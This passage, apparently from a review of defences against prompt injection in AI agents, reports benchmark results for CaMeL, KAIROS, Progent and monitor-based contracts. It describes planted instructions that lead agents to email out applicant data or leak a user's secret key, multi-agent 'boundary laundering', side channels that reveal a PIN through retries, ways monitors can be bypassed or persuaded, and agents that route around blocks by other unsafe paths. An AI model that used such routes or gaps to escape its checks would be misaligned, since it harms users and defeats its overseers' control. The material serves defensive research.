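| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

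Adapting raised the same attacker's success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, one of the filters from the 2025 retest, but barely helped against CaMeL. The attacker had only six rounds, but there is good reason to expect the same result with more, because the interpreter's decisions do not depend on how an attack is worded. All remaining successes against CaMeL came from the travel tasks, where quoted hotel reviews may again have been counted as attacks.

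The loss of usefulness is much larger than the seven points in the original result. These are mostly small models, and CaMeL's planner has the difficult task of writing a program to process data it has never seen. Stronger models lose less. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced usefulness by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so this loss comes from planning without seeing the data.

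CaMeL completed fewer tasks with its security policies on in one test. Garby and colleagues, who were comparing CaMeL with their own system, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without policies and 18 with them. When the policies were on, the attack failed in every attack run that finished.

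But few of the attacks in this benchmark needed policies to stop them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve, so planning in advance was normally enough to block the attack. On the other 47, CaMeL without policies still resisted all 141 attempts with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. The policies therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped very few extra attacks. They would be more useful against an attacker who concentrated on redirecting permitted actions, as in the example of Bob's address.

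### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that several CaMeL agents working together can lose the guarantee that each has alone. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. Someone has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

One agent queries the database and returns the result to the coordinator. Both treat the planted text as data and keep to their plans. The coordinator then puts the summary into its instruction to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planner treats the instruction as its user's request, as CaMeL specifies, and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy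 of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted tool is vulnerable to it.

Their remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with the remedy. By the rule of three, zero successes in 949 cases is still compatible with a rate of about 0.3% for each model, so the reason to expect a lower rate is again the interpreter's design.

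### Harm that the check does not cover

The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks whose only result is text. For example, a forged letter could lead an assistant to tell a manager that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the manager could then pay the wrong people. The assistant would only have read a letter and written a summary, both of which it was allowed to do.

Tasks in which untrusted text determines what the system does are harder still. If a user asks the system to pay the bill in a certain file and an attacker has replaced the bill, the tags correctly record that the amount and the account came from the file, as the user requested. The system can either forbid payments based on files or accept the risk. Garby and colleagues built a system whose planner can declare in advance that it will trust such data. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both times by replacing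 the contents of a payment file. Without that permission the attack failed, but with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, the system completed 30 of 48 ordinary runs, down from 36.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It fixes in advance which actions can run, but false information on the screen can still steer the agent to a harmful branch of its plan.

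When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, CaMeL can prompt the user for approval, which makes the user part of the safeguard. Its developers acknowledge that people tire of these requests when they get too many. Someone who approves 50 harmless emails a day may well approve the 51st without reading the address. Willison mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message when he was jet-lagged.

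Policies and tags can also be wrong, and an interpreter will enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. If a user pastes text from an attacker's web page into a request, the system will treat the attacker's words as the user's own. Policies are also hard to write precisely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

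Finally, information can leak through a side channel, a route that the tags do not track. Garby and colleagues found two in CaMeL. The first arises when a secret, such as an account balance, determines whether a program changes some variable. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it, even though an unchanged variable can reveal just as much. An attacker who controls only data cannot write the program, so this leak occurs only if the planner happens to write code with the flaw.

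The second arises because CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking does not cover. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it, which would take 14 attempts for a four-digit PIN.

CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues give such a proof for their own system, and a computer has checked it. They prove a form of noninterference, meaning that changing data an observer isn't allowed to see does not change the probabilities of what the observer does see. This form does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

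### Monitors and the paths they cover

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. Other groups put a monitor around an existing agent, and in 2026 several specified what such a monitor can guarantee. Li and colleagues judged that only defences outside the model could be both non-bypassable and tamper-proof. They added that such a check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers, as the unguarded command line showed in their tests. They also warned that a compromised agent may be able to influence a monitor that is itself a language model, because the monitor reads text that the agent controls.

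David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, turn these conditions into a theorem. One of their examples is an agent that looks for security flaws in a client's website. Its contract permits two kinds of web request that only read, at most 10,000 requests, addresses within the client's domain, and reports to a single dashboard. A monitor compares each attempted action *e*ᵢ with the contract *C* and with everything the agent has already done, and lets it proceed only if

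Adm(*e*ᵢ; *e*₁, …, *e*ᵢ₋₁; *C*)

is true, where Adm stands for "admissible". If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to another company's domain, the monitor allows the first request and blocks the next. It would also block an attempt to send the findings to an attacker, whether the agent had obeyed a planted instruction or had its own reasons.

The theorem, whose core has been checked by computer, guarantees that the agent's completed actions satisfy the contract whatever the model does. This goes further than CaMeL's guarantee because it does not assume that any part of the agent behaves well. But it covers only actions that reach the monitor before they happen and with a correct description. A monitor deep in the operating system can fail this condition because it sees web traffic in encrypted form and cannot tell a request that reads a page from one that changes it. David and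 colleagues also exclude mistakes in the contract, messages hidden in permitted content or in its timing, and anything that bypasses the monitor.

One way to cover more paths is to run the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with few connections to the outside. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that puts its monitor at the boundary between the virtual machine and the outside. Tool calls, typed commands and scripts written by the agent all reach that boundary as file or network operations.

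They distinguish confinement, where nothing leaves the machine until the monitor releases it, from authorisation, where the monitor releases only what it should. They guarantee only confinement, and only if the monitor controls every channel the machine has. If an operator leaves another internet connection open by mistake, the guarantee no longer holds.

KAIROS can postpone an authorisation decision. For example, instructions on a web page might lead a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the user saves a version of the code. Many such scripts are harmless, so the monitor holds the change and lets the agent continue working on a private copy of the files. If the script then tries to send the user's secret key to a stranger, the monitor blocks the message and discards the script.

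On AgentDojo, KAIROS cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without it. But by default a language model makes the postponed decisions, and an attacker may be able to persuade it. A strict version that refuses everything its written policy doesn't clearly allow was about as secure in the tests but completed only 42.7% of tasks. Most of the regained usefulness therefore depends on the language model's judgement, which nobody can guarantee.

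### Whether the protection is worth its cost

A blocked agent may also try another route. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding comes from a single study, and the reviewers give it their lowest certainty rating.

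Looser rules reduce task completion less, at least on predictable work. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of privileges, lowered task completion by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the adaptive attacker succeeded between 0.5% and 7.7% of the time. On a set of more open-ended tasks, however, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% with Progent and 46.7% without it. It is hard to confine an agent with rules written at the start of a task if what it will need becomes clear only along the way.

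Supporters of strict enforcement can reply that some actions are dangerous enough to justify the loss. Let *V* be the value of a completed task, *c* the share of tasks lost to the check, *a* the share of tasks that meet an attack, *s* the chance that the attack would otherwise succeed, and *L* the damage it would do. If the check stops every attack, it pays for itself when

*a* × *s* × *L* > *c* × *V*

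Suppose a task is worth $5 and the check makes 30 in every 100 tasks fail, which costs $1.50 per task. If one task in 1,000 meets an attack and one attack in ten would succeed, the check prevents one successful attack in every 10,000 tasks, so it is worth using if a successful attack would do more than $15,000 of damage. Damage that large is implausible for an assistant that sorts newsletters but quite likely for one that can pay a company's suppliers. The least reliable part of the calculation is *a* × *s*, the chance that a task meets an attack that would succeed, because attackers will go wherever they can do the most damage and will improve with practice.

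The reply is persuasive for actions such as making large payments, deleting records or publishing software. It also allows a policy that lets an agent read and draft freely and applies the full check only to the few tools that can do serious harm. Paying suppliers requires the agent to act on a document from outside, so the check will often have to refer the decision to a person. If it does so only for payments above a certain size, that person may see a few requests a week and have time to compare the account number with an earlier invoice.
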